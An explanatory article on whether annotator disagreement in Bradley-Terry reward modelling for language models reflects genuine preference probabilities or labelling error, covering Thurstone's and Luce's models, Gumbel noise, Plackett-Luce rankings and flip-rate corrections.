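# Annotator disagreement in the Bradley-Terry model: preference probability or labelling error

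## Background: pairwise comparisons, reward models and two ways to read disagreement

Developers train large language models partly on human judgments. A person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and training on many thousands of such picks moves the model towards responses that people favour. People often disagree about which response is better. The usual statistical tool for turning their picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response in a pair a chance of being picked. If one response has a 70 percent chance, the other should get about 30 picks in 100. The formula does not determine whether those 30 picks are information about human preferences, which a language model ought to learn, or mistakes, which developers ought to correct for.

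Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, and review its use in sport, voting and psychology. A chess player may win seven of ten games against an opponent and lose three, and nobody calls the losses errors in the record. Judgments of text are harder to classify, because a rater's choice can reflect taste or a mistake.

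### How a comparison is collected

A comparison consists of a prompt (the user's request), two responses to it, a rater, and a recorded winner. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test, and gave them written instructions. To save time, they had contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

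Raters often grade their preferences on a finer scale than the training data records. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two responses side by side and chose from five options, running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favour one response. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on training from human feedback that almost everyone then reduces such grades to one chosen and one rejected response. The resulting data contains the prompt and the two labelled responses, but omits how strongly the rater preferred one and usually who the rater was.

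Developers have sometimes kept more of the information in people's judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. When a person called two clips equally good, the researchers stored the judgment as half a vote for each. When the person could not compare them, the researchers left the pair out.

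Most pairs also get only one judgment. Ouyang and colleagues report this for their own data and give cost as the reason. A single label cannot show disagreement. If people split 70/30 on a pair, the dataset records only a win for one response, and 30% of the time that is the less popular one.

Suppose we have 100 judgments of one pair, and 70 favour response A while 30 favour response B. The preference probability, written *p*, is the chance that a randomly drawn judgment of the pair favours A. We can estimate *p* from 100 judgments only to within about nine percentage points either way, but sampling error is a side issue here, so let *p* be exactly 0.7.

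### From a 70/30 split to a reward gap

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score, *r*, and ties the preference probability to the difference between the two scores:

p = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, or logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any real number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the two scores are equal, their difference is zero and the probability is σ(0), or one half. As the first score rises above the second, the probability increases quickly at first and then levels off just below 1.

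Running the curve backwards requires the log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 70 percent preference has odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They equal the difference in scores, which is the reward gap:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.847

Some other splits, for scale:

| Split of judgments | Odds | Reward gap |
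|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 70/30 | 2.33 | 0.847 |
| 80/20 | 4 | 1.386 |
| 90/10 | 9 | 2.197 |
| 99/1 | 99 | 4.595 |

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 0.847 and 0 make the same prediction as scores of 10.847 and 10. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that the data determine the scores only up to a constant. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, so a 70 percent expected score corresponds to a lead of about 147 points whether the players are beginners or masters.

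The scale also has no maximum. A 100/0 split would need an infinite gap, so no finite gap can express that A is the right answer and that every competent rater would choose it.

### What developers do with the scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it on recorded comparisons, adjusting it so that the differences between its scores predict as well as possible which response the annotator chose. Because its scores depend on the text, it can score responses that no human has judged and learn a 70/30 split in labels from many similar pairs that each have one label.

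Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the language model. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the version from before RLHF.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons, using the change in its own probabilities relative to the reference model as the score. DPO and reward model training both use the Bradley-Terry formula, so the question of what a 70/30 split means arises for both.

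### Two readings of the same pair

On the probability reading, the reward model should learn the probability 0.7 itself. The 30 judgments for B are as valid as the 70 for A, and together they describe how people respond to this pair. This reading fits Rafailov and colleagues' description of the formula's output as the human preference distribution. Pukdee and colleagues also make the preference probability the target of learning, before they assume anything about scores. A reward model is therefore right about this pair if it scores A 0.847 above B. A lead of 3 would pick the same winner but would be wrong, because it corresponds to a 95 percent preference.

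On the error reading, A is better and 30 judgments are wrong. The figure of 0.7 describes the raters' attention, skill and available time. More careful raters might have split 95/5 on the same texts. The model should learn that A is better, and the 30 dissenting labels make that harder to learn.

Researchers use the same formula for both readings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who choose the higher-scoring response with a probability given by a sigmoid of the score difference, and it treats that probability as the chance of a correct label. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, finds that 33.6 percent differ from the labels the scores alone would give, and calls this difference "preference noise". Someone who held the probability reading could call the same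 labels a faithful sample of human preferences.

Christiano and colleagues combined both readings. They took the sigmoid as the human's probability of preferring a clip, then added a 10 percent chance that the human answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the choice is. Of the 100 judgments above, ten would be random, and five of those would go to B by chance. The other 25 votes for B would be real preferences. They assumed the 10 percent figure, and a different one would divide the same 30 votes differently between preference and error.

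Suppose the prompt asks what causes the seasons, response A explains the tilt of the Earth's axis, and response B claims that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. Thirty votes for B are errors, and hardly anyone would want a language model to learn them. Suppose instead that the prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, an example Lambert uses, and that A rhymes and B doesn't. It is hard to call thirty votes for B errors in this case.

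The two cases produce the same count, and many real pairs mix them, as when one response is slightly less accurate but rather better written. Even if the disagreement comes from labelling error, the majority may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If enough labelers do so, the 70 votes are the mistaken ones.

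People often adopt one of the two readings when they prepare data, without much argument for it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, collected three to five independent judgments of each pair, filtered out outliers, and kept the three that agreed most. If five annotators each vote for one side or the other, at least three must agree, so a pair that split three to two can end up looking unanimous. By contrast, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) counted each annotator's judgment as a vote and turned the votes into a fraction for the model to match. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings of each response to a set of open-ended prompts in order to study the spread, since several responses to such a prompt may be equally valid. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the field's open questions.

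### Whose probability?

The probability reading is also incomplete. A probability of 0.7 that "a randomly drawn judgment" favours A depends on who makes the judgments, because people differ. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models this by giving each annotator their own scores and their own probability of choosing A. The 0.7 in the data is then the average of those probabilities and need not match any one annotator's.

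Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how many different situations can hide behind one such average. For a 70/30 split, three of them are easy to picture:

- All raters are alike. Each has a 70 percent chance of choosing A and might choose B if asked again tomorrow.
- The raters fall into two camps. Seventy in a hundred would choose A every time, and thirty would choose B every time.
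- Forty in a hundred prefer A, and the other sixty have no preference. The form has no button for a tie, so the sixty pick at random, and half of them land on each side.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous either-or labels cannot separate these cases, however many one collects. Separating them requires a different way of asking, such as asking the same person twice or allowing people to abstain. Even then, the answers may not fully settle which reading is right, because thirty people who choose B every time may prefer B or may all share the same false belief about the seasons.

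The reward gap that a model learns from pooled labels is also not the average of the individuals' gaps. Suppose half the people in a population choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half are indifferent. The pooled probability is 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of 0.847. The individual gaps are 2.197 and 0, and their average is about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75 percent preference for A.

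A different pool of raters can also give a different answer. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two pools of annotators judged the same items, and the result reversed on 29.8 percent of them. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT learned the preferences of paid contractors, mostly living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. They do not claim that this group is the right source. Anyone who treats a preference probability of 0.7 as the fact to learn has to specify that it applies to these raters under these instructions, and then decide whether the model should serve those people.

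Under the error reading, that question doesn't arise, but someone has to decide which answer is correct. An astronomer can do this for the seasons example, but there is no obvious person to ask about the goldfish poem.

When users send the prompt, the trained model could give A every time. It could also give A seven times in ten and B the other three, in proportion to the votes, or try to find out which sort of person is asking. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should perhaps know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. With the poem, some variety would do no harm and might please more people. The developer usually doesn't have 100 judgments, only one label marking A or B as the winner, and has to decide what training on that label should make the model do.

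## How the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models produce disagreement

The Bradley-Terry formula assigns response B a 30 percent chance of winning but doesn't include a reason why anyone would pick it. The psychologists and statisticians who worked on such formulas disagreed about the source of this probability. Some looked for it within a single person, while others specified the probabilities without giving a cause.

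### One observer on different occasions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered an observer who repeatedly compares the same two things, such as two samples of handwriting, and doesn't always give the same answer. He concluded that how good a sample seems varies from one look to the next, scattering around a most common value. The observer picks whichever sample seems better at that moment.

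Thurstone called the spread of these impressions the discriminal dispersion. An ambiguous sample, which looks good on one day and poor on another, has a large one. His law ties the share of judgments to the distance between the two samples on a psychological scale:

S_A − S_B = x · √(d_A² + d_B² − 2ρ·d_A·d_B)

Here d_A and d_B are the two dispersions, x is the share of votes for A converted into standard deviations of a normal curve (0.524 for 70 percent), and ρ is the correlation between the two impressions. Thurstone's example of a source of correlation is a generous mood, which raises the observer's opinion of both samples. If it raises both equally, it changes no choices. If the dispersions are equal and the impressions uncorrelated, a 70/30 split in favor of A puts A ahead by 0.742 of a dispersion.

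He left the cause of the fluctuation open, writing that readers could call the process "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical" because the law works the same way in each case. He also extended the law from one observer to a group in which each person judges each pair once, but he was less sure of this step. He thought it safe if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices". Preference datasets for language models depend on this extension, since their labels come from many people, few of whom see the same pair twice.

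### Probabilities without a cause

Bradley and Terry (1952) gave every item in a set a positive worth, *w*, and postulated that A beats B with probability w_A / (w_A + w_B). If A has a worth of 7 and B has a worth of 3, A wins 70 percent of the time. Their paper does not model impressions of the items. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, calls the approach a heuristic extension of the two-item case, where there is only one probability to estimate, and it and its complement can be treated as measures of the two items' worth. The score *r* in a reward model is the natural logarithm of the worth, so the Bradley-Terry formula is the sigmoid formula in another notation.

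Bradley came to the problem through taste testing, where no instrument can measure what the tasters report. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compare roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. When the judges' answers are pooled, the fitted worths give diet 2 a 63 percent chance of beating diet 1. When they are fitted separately, the chance is 90 percent for the first judge and 36 percent for the second. Bradley's test for differences among the diets gives a total chi-square of 9.58, of which the pooled preferences account for only 1.07. Most of the rest comes from disagreement between the judges, which Bradley and Terry could see because they had kept the judges' answers separate.

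R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the same formula in 1959 from his choice axiom. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains that the axiom requires the chances of picking items from a small set to stay in the same proportions as in any larger set that contains them. Suppose responses A, B and C have worths of 49, 21 and 9, which add up to 79. Someone choosing the best of the three picks A 62 percent of the time, B 27 percent and C 11 percent. If we remove C, the odds of A against B stay at 49 to 21, which is again a 70/30 split.

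The axiom can fail when two options are nearly the same. Fang and colleagues mention the standard red bus and blue bus counterexample. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The city then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. If the commuter likes the two buses equally, the axiom implies that the car's share falls to a third, although the new bus gives the commuter no reason to drive less. Two near-identical responses to one prompt raise the same problem.

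### From noise to the sigmoid

Thurstone's varying impressions lead to Bradley and Terry's formula if the noise has a particular shape. Let the impression that a response makes be its score plus a random term:

impression of A = r_A + s·G_A, and impression of B = r_B + s·G_B

G_A and G_B are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The noise scale *s* sets how far the impressions spread. The rater picks the response with the higher impression. Suppose *s* is 1, the scores are 0.847 for A and 0 for B, and the draws are −0.3 for A and 1.1 for B. The impressions are then 0.547 and 1.1, so the rater picks B.

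To find how often A wins, first fix A's impression at some value *x*. The chance that B's impression falls below *x* is exp(−e^(−(x − r_B)/s)). Multiply this by the probability density of A's impression at *x*, then add up over every possible *x*. If we write w_A = e^(r_A/s) and w_B = e^(r_B/s), and substitute u = e^(−x/s), the sum becomes a simple integral:

P(A beats B) = ∫ w_A · e^(−(w_A + w_B)u) du, from 0 to ∞ = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

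Dividing the top and bottom by w_A gives σ((r_A − r_B)/s), the sigmoid of the gap divided by the noise scale. When s = 1, this is the formula that reward models use.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh that gives a reason for choosing the Gumbel curve. Thompson and Singh supposed that a sensation results from a great many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of these stimuli, it follows a normal curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, it follows a Gumbel curve for many kinds of stimuli, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

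Thurstone's simplest model and the Bradley-Terry model give almost the same probabilities for pairs. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 85.3 percent of the time, and Bradley-Terry predicts 84.5 percent. Telling the two models apart with any confidence would take roughly 8,000 judgments of A against C.

Yellott (1977) proved that choices between pairs cannot establish that the noise is Gumbel, because other noise distributions reproduce the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly. The Gumbel distribution becomes the only one that fits Luce's axiom when people also choose among three items. Yellott also proved that Thurstone's model must have Gumbel noise under a weaker condition, which is that choice probabilities stay the same when every option is duplicated the same number of times. For example, a person offered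 one cup each of coffee, tea and milk should be as likely to choose coffee as when offered ten identical cups of each.

The mathematics does not specify what the noise is. It could favour B because the rater skimmed A and missed its best paragraph, wanted something short that afternoon, or had just read a terrible response that made B look good. Alternatively, each rater may have fixed impressions of A and B that differ from other raters' impressions, in which case the randomness comes from which rater is drawn from the population. All of these produce a 70/30 split if the differences follow the right logistic curve. Hamilton and colleagues collect some two dozen derivations of the formula, and several involve no perception, including ones based on a sudden-death play-off and the playground game of conkers.

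### Only the ratio shows up in the data

The score gap and the noise scale enter the formula only as a ratio. A gap of 0.847 with a noise scale of 1 gives a preference probability of 70 percent, and so does a gap of 8.47 with a noise scale of 10. No number of votes can distinguish the two cases. Reward-model training in effect sets the noise scale *s* to 1, so it measures scores in units of the noise scale. Thurstone explicitly used the discriminal dispersion as his unit.

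Suppose that the gap stays at 0.847 and the noise changes:

| Noise scale | Gap divided by noise | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 84.5% |
| 0.25 | 3.39 | 97% |
| approaching 0 | no limit | approaching 100% |

Under the error reading, the target is the last row, where there is no noise and everyone picks A, while under the probability reading it is whichever row the data came from. The hypothetical careful raters who split 95/5 would have a noise scale of about 0.29 if their scores for the two texts are the same as everyone else's. But they might also care about different things, and then part of the change from 70% to 95% would come from a change in the gap between the two texts' scores.

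Bradley-Terry also assumes the same noise scale for every response. Thurstone allowed each item its own dispersion and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly describes Bradley-Terry reward models as the special case in which each response's quality follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. Its proposed reward model learns a distribution of quality for each response, which can have two peaks if annotators disagree. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so it has to represent a small difference that everyone sees clearly and a large difference that people see poorly as the same gap in scores.

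### The product rule

The formula does make one claim about disagreement that data can contradict. If each response has a score, the odds multiply along a chain. A beats B at odds of 7 to 3, and B beats C at odds of 7 to 3, so A must beat C at odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5 percent:

(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9 ≈ 5.44, and 49 / (49 + 9) ≈ 0.845

This is the product rule. Hamilton and colleagues trace its use as a foundation for the model to I. J. Good in 1955. They also show that the rule holds for every three items exactly when there are scores that reproduce all the probabilities.

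The rule also applies to circular judgments. If three raters each judge a different pair, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155, or 7.6 percent. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.845 × 0.3 × 0.3, which is also 7.6 percent, as the rule requires. About 15 percent of such triples will therefore be circular even when the model is exactly right, so a circular result is not evidence that a rater made a mistake.

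Bradley reports a taste test that can be used to check the rule, with 372 comparisons among four versions of one product. Version 2 beat version 3 in 46 of 63 comparisons, and version 3 beat version 1 in 39 of 54. Multiplying those odds gives version 2 an 88 percent chance of beating version 1. It won 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80 percent. The difference is within sampling error for groups this small, and Bradley found no reason to doubt the model when he tested it on the whole table. In his experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fits. He writes that when it fails, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack, and people judge it on that.

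Passing the test doesn't show which reading is correct, because Gumbel-distributed mistakes and Gumbel-distributed differences of taste both satisfy the rule. Failing it is more informative. If every rater flipped 30 percent of the correct labels at random, A would beat C 70 percent of the time, well below the 84.5 percent that the rule predicts. A population split into groups with opposing preferences can also break the rule. Most preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so they can't be used for this test, which needs many judgments of each of the three pairs formed from the same three responses.

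### When someone ranks three responses

InstructGPT's contractors ranked several responses at once. The usual model for rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett, who published it in 1975. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability that the rater picks a given response is its worth divided by the total worth of the responses not yet ranked.

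With worths of 49, 21 and 9, the rater puts A first with probability 49/79. That leaves B and C, and B comes next with probability 21/30. The chance of the ranking A, B, C is therefore 0.620 × 0.7, or 0.434. The other five orders follow in the same way:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.434 |
| B, A, C | 0.225 |
| A, C, B | 0.186 |
| C, A, B | 0.080 |
| B, C, A | 0.041 |
| C, B, A | 0.034 |

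A ranks above B in three of these orders, and their probabilities add up to 0.70. The probabilities of the orders that rank A above C add up to 0.845. For every pair, the Plackett-Luce model gives the same probability as Bradley-Terry.

The most likely ranking follows the scores, yet 57 percent of rankings depart from it. The error reading implies that more than half of the raters made a mistake, while the probability reading implies that none did and that a dataset in which everyone answered A, B, C would be suspicious. The contrast is larger for longer lists. If each response has a 70 percent chance of beating the next one down, the chance that a rater reproduces the score order is 26 percent for four responses and 1.6 percent for nine, the smallest and largest numbers that InstructGPT's contractors ranked.

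Gumbel noise also generates these rankings. Fang and colleagues describe drawing one noise term for each response, adding it to the response's score, and sorting by the totals. Because each response has only one total, the ranking cannot contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. A person who judges those three pairs on separate days, with fresh noise each time, can produce one. Pairs that developers extract from rankings therefore look more consistent than separate judgments would, even if the rater is just as uncertain.

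The probability of a ranking also depends on the procedure the rater uses, as well as on the rater's opinion of the texts. Suppose that the rater has the same 70 percent preferences on pairs but picks the worst response first and works upward. If these choices also follow Luce's rule, the probability of the order A, C, B rises from 18.6 to 22.5 percent, and that of B, A, C falls by the same amount.

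### What a "true" probability commits one to

To call 0.7 the true probability is to predict, at the least, that the share of votes for A would settle at 70 percent if the same pool of raters kept judging this pair under the same instructions. Anyone with the money to collect more votes could check this. The prediction doesn't require scores, and it could hold in a population where the Bradley-Terry model is badly wrong.

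The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one score per response determines the 0.7 and every other preference probability. Bradley contrasts this with a more general model that gives each pair its own free probability. For four items, the general model has six free probabilities, while Bradley-Terry has three free scores. A person can accept the six probabilities but reject the scores, and may have to if the probabilities violate the product rule. Whether the probabilities are real is then a separate question from what training recovers.

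The strict probability reading is harder to accept when it comes to noise. If 0.7 is the truth to be learned, the rater's fatigue and haste are part of that truth. Suppose a developer gives raters twice as long, which halves the noise and moves the split from 70 to 84.5 percent. On this reading, both figures are correct, the first for rushed raters and the second for unhurried ones. Few developers act as if they believe this. OpenAI screened the contractors who rated outputs for InstructGPT, which would have been an odd thing to spend money on if the judgments of any rater in any state were equally good data.

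One reply is that the true probability is that of careful, well-informed raters. This is reasonable, but it partly adopts the error reading, because it treats rushed votes as distorted measurements of what careful raters would prefer. It also leaves open how careful the raters should be. As they become more careful, disagreement from misreading should disappear, leaving differences of taste. The formula does not determine in advance how much of the 30 percent would remain.

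### Preference or error in choice theory

Economists and psychologists have argued over this for decades, in work that isn't about language models. Blavatskyy (2020) names several possible reasons why a person might choose differently when given the same options again, including attributes that the researcher does not observe, imprecise preferences, and random errors. With unobserved attributes, the person may be consistent, and the probability describes what the researcher doesn't know. For example, a rater who always prefers numbered lists seems to choose at random if the data leave out formatting. With imprecise preferences, the person has no settled preference. Random errors are the only case in which the person has a settled preference and fails to act on it.

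Luce called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality", and Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) support this with a theorem. They start from the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard economic test of whether someone's choices from different menus fit one order of preference, with ties allowed. They prove that choices satisfy Luce's axiom exactly when the options a person ever picks from a menu are all tied for best under such an order, and the person breaks those ties randomly in a consistent way.

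On this account, the 30 votes for B are not errors, because B is as good as A. But then the 70 votes for A show only how the tie tends to break, not that A is better. Bradley-Terry gives every response with a finite score some chance of winning, so this account would make all such responses to a prompt tied for best, including the one that explains the seasons by the Earth's distance from the Sun. People who train reward models can hardly accept this, since they use the 70 votes to score A above B. The theorem shows that someone could describe the choices this way, but it does not establish that raters are in fact indifferent.

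Other theorists take Luce's formula as a model of imperfect discrimination, in which each option has a definite value to a person who has trouble telling close values apart. The curve fits this account because the minority share shrinks as the gap in value grows, just as people confuse similar weights more often than very different ones. The curve also fits the rival account, since a slight advantage in style will win over some readers and a large one will win over nearly everybody.

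Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* can be quoted both for and against treating disagreement as error. The paper compares his own law with Weber's law, which concerns how large a difference between two stimuli has to be before people notice it. Applying Weber's law involves counting correct judgments, which is possible because a balance can show which of two cylinders is heavier. Thurstone's law uses no physical measurements, so he wrote that it has "no objective criterion" of correctness and that its proportions are "merely proportions of similar judgments". But a few paragraphs later he described both laws as dealing with "errors of judgment".

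The slip is easy to make because the arithmetic is the same for lifting cylinders and grading handwriting. A researcher can compare two cylinders on a balance, count the wrong answers and learn how often people err at each difference in weight. Without such a check, treating the 30 votes as mistakes requires adding an assumption about how often raters record the wrong answer.

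## Disagreement modelled as labelling error

There are good reasons to assume raters often record the wrong answer. The contractors who judged clips for Christiano and colleagues got a task description of one or two sentences and worked through several hundred to several thousand pairs, averaging three to five seconds on each. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of poor labels in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They also expect unmonitored raters to start answering at random to save effort. They don't measure how often any of this happens, but experience with long questionnaires makes it plausible.

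Suppose a rater wants a correct explanation of the seasons, skims response B, misses its claim that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, and clicks B. If a colleague pointed out the claim, the rater would take the vote back. A language model trained on that vote learns to give explanations that this rater doesn't want. The best argument for treating disagreement as labelling error is that such votes are no evidence of what anyone values, however many are collected. This argument also suggests a test for error, which is whether the rater would withdraw the vote on learning what they had missed. Someone who picked the unrhymed goldfish poem because they like unrhymed poems would not withdraw their vote.

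Researchers often call disagreement noise without applying any such test. *DMoERM* (2024), a paper on reward models, cites agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent between annotators and concludes that they add a lot of noise to the training data. In its own experiment, three annotators compared 200 pairs of creative texts. For half of the pairs, they only chose the better text. For the other half, they first scored five aspects, such as readability and logic, and then chose. They agreed more often when they scored the aspects first. Perhaps the scoring made them read more carefully, in which case some of the disagreement without scoring was error. But the checklist may also have led people with different tastes to weigh the same five things.

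### Reversed labels and random answers

The simplest error model gives every label the same chance of being the reverse of what the rater should have recorded. This chance is the flip rate, ε. Let *p* now stand for the preference probability with labelling errors taken out, and let *q* be the share of recorded votes that go to A. A vote for A is either a correct record of a preference for A or a reversed record of a preference for B, so

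q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If 75 of 100 raters prefer A and the flip rate is 10 percent, the dataset records 67.5 of those 75 as votes for A, along with 2.5 of the 25 who prefer B. The total is 70. Flips always pull the recorded split towards 50/50, and anyone who knows the flip rate can undo the pull:

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, apply this formula to experts' comparisons of crystals. They note that data can identify the flip rate only if the rate is below one half. If only 25 percent of raters preferred A, a flip rate of 90 percent would also produce 70 votes for A.

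Another model has raters answer at random some of the time. With the 10 percent chance that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

q = 0.9 · σ(gap) + 0.05

Setting *q* to 0.7 gives σ(gap) = 0.65 / 0.9, or about 0.722, and a reward gap of 0.956, compared with 0.847 under the plain formula. The correction is larger for lopsided pairs. A 94/6 split implies a gap of 2.75 under the plain formula and 4.49 after correcting for random answers. At 95/5 the corrected gap is infinite, because random answering alone would produce the 5% of votes for B.

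A random answer is right half the time, so a 10 percent chance of answering at random has the same effect on the votes as a 5 percent flip rate. The flip model describes a rater who misreads the form, and the random-answer model describes one who stops reading, but the two models cannot be distinguished from the votes alone.

If random answers alone caused a 70/30 split, raters would have to be guessing on 60 percent of pairs, which is hard to believe of contractors who passed a screening test. Most people who use these models therefore include some real disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' version, a rater pays attention with probability η and otherwise chooses either response with equal probability. An attentive rater's label is still a draw from the population's preferences. They write that one cannot be certain a label is mistaken just because other people would have chosen differently.

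### Errors on close calls

With a constant flip rate, a rater is as likely to slip on the seasons question as on two nearly identical poems. It is more natural to expect mistakes where the responses are close, which is where the simulated raters in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* make most of theirs. If the true rewards of two responses differ by Δr, then

P(correct label) = σ(β · Δr)

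where β here stands for the annotator's ability. At zero, the annotator guesses.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a noise scale of 1/β, so the Gumbel derivation covers it too. Only the interpretation has changed, from the chance that someone prefers A to the chance that someone correctly identifies A as better. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise introduces Bradley-Terry as the probability that evaluators, who don't know the true scores, "prefer the correct item". *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* uses both interpretations. It derives the formula from annotators with fixed biases, so that a vote for B reflects a difference between people, and a few pages later treats such a vote as a wrong label.

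The simulation used an existing reward model in place of the human annotator and treated its scores as the true ones. The researchers generated 40,000 labels at each of six levels of annotator ability, from β = 0.5 to β = 10, which gave error rates from 38 percent down to 5 percent. They trained new reward models on the labels, used those to pick the best of many candidate responses, and scored the picks with the original model. Bradley-Terry reward models did better than ordinary classifiers when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong, but their performance fell faster as errors increased. "Wrong" has a clear meaning in the simulation because the researchers chose the true scores. The finding applies to human labels only if human dissent is also error around a single true score.

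The choice of interpretation affects what counts as better data. The paper recommends having annotators compare responses to different prompts, because such responses tend to differ more in reward. It calculates that, for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s, widening the differences so that β²s² rises from 1 to 10 raises the share of pairs labelled correctly from 67.5 to 84 percent. This is an improvement if disagreement is labelling error, because the same annotators make fewer mistakes, but if disagreement reflects preference probabilities, the votes are more lopsided and describe people's preferences no more accurately than before.

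### Three explanations of one split

With a constant flip rate, many combinations of preference and error produce 70 votes for A. Three of them are:

| Preference probability without errors (p) | Flip rate (ε) | Reward gap | Sincere votes for B | Mistaken votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.847 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 1.099 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | no limit | 0 | 30 |

The top row is the probability reading, and the bottom row is the pure error reading. Any flip rate between the two also fits the data, given the right preference probability. Another ten thousand votes on this pair would make the estimate of *q* = 0.7 more precise but would not rule out any of these explanations, because a single equation cannot determine both *p* and ε.

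Votes on other pairs can help. If people sometimes flip labels or answer at random whatever the pair, some votes will go to the worse response even when the choice is obvious. Under plain Bradley-Terry those votes disappear as the gap widens:

| Reward gap | Votes for the worse response, Bradley-Terry | With 10% random answers added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.847 | 30% | 32% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% |
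| 6 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

The two columns differ clearly only toward the bottom of the table. With a gap of 6, a hundred votes would include about five for the worse response if raters sometimes answer at random, and usually none if they don't. A fairly cheap experiment could therefore detect a constant error rate, provided that someone picks the obvious pairs without looking at the votes first.

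The same reasoning shows that the bottom row of the earlier table can't describe a whole dataset. If nobody really disagreed and every label had a 30 percent chance of being reversed, every pair would split 70/30. A few pairs that reliably split 95/5 with the same raters are enough to refute this. To still treat all dissent as error, the model has to let the error rate vary from pair to pair, and the obvious way is to make errors more common on close calls.

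If labelling errors follow σ(βΔr), they become rare on obvious pairs, just as minority preferences do under Bradley-Terry. The two interpretations predict the same distribution of votes on every pair, so obvious pairs cannot distinguish them. A few dissenting votes on an obvious pair are not necessarily mistakes either, since five people in a hundred may sincerely prefer the response that everyone else thinks is worse.

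### An estimate from experts

Okabe and colleagues applied this reasoning to real judgments, about crystals rather than text. They were looking for materials with flat electronic bands, meaning that the electrons' energy barely changes with their momentum. Researchers in materials science and condensed-matter physics compared pairs of band diagrams and chose the one they preferred. A numerical score for flatness already existed and could have served as the answer key. By that score, 21 percent of the experts' votes on the training pairs were wrong.

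The team fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a constant flip rate to 3,504 of the experts' votes and estimated the flip rate on held-out comparisons. The flip rate was about 5 percent, a quarter of what would be needed to explain the votes against the score. They concluded that the experts shared a criterion that the score had left out. For instance, the experts favoured some materials whose bands are flat along only part of the diagram, but the score rejects such materials.

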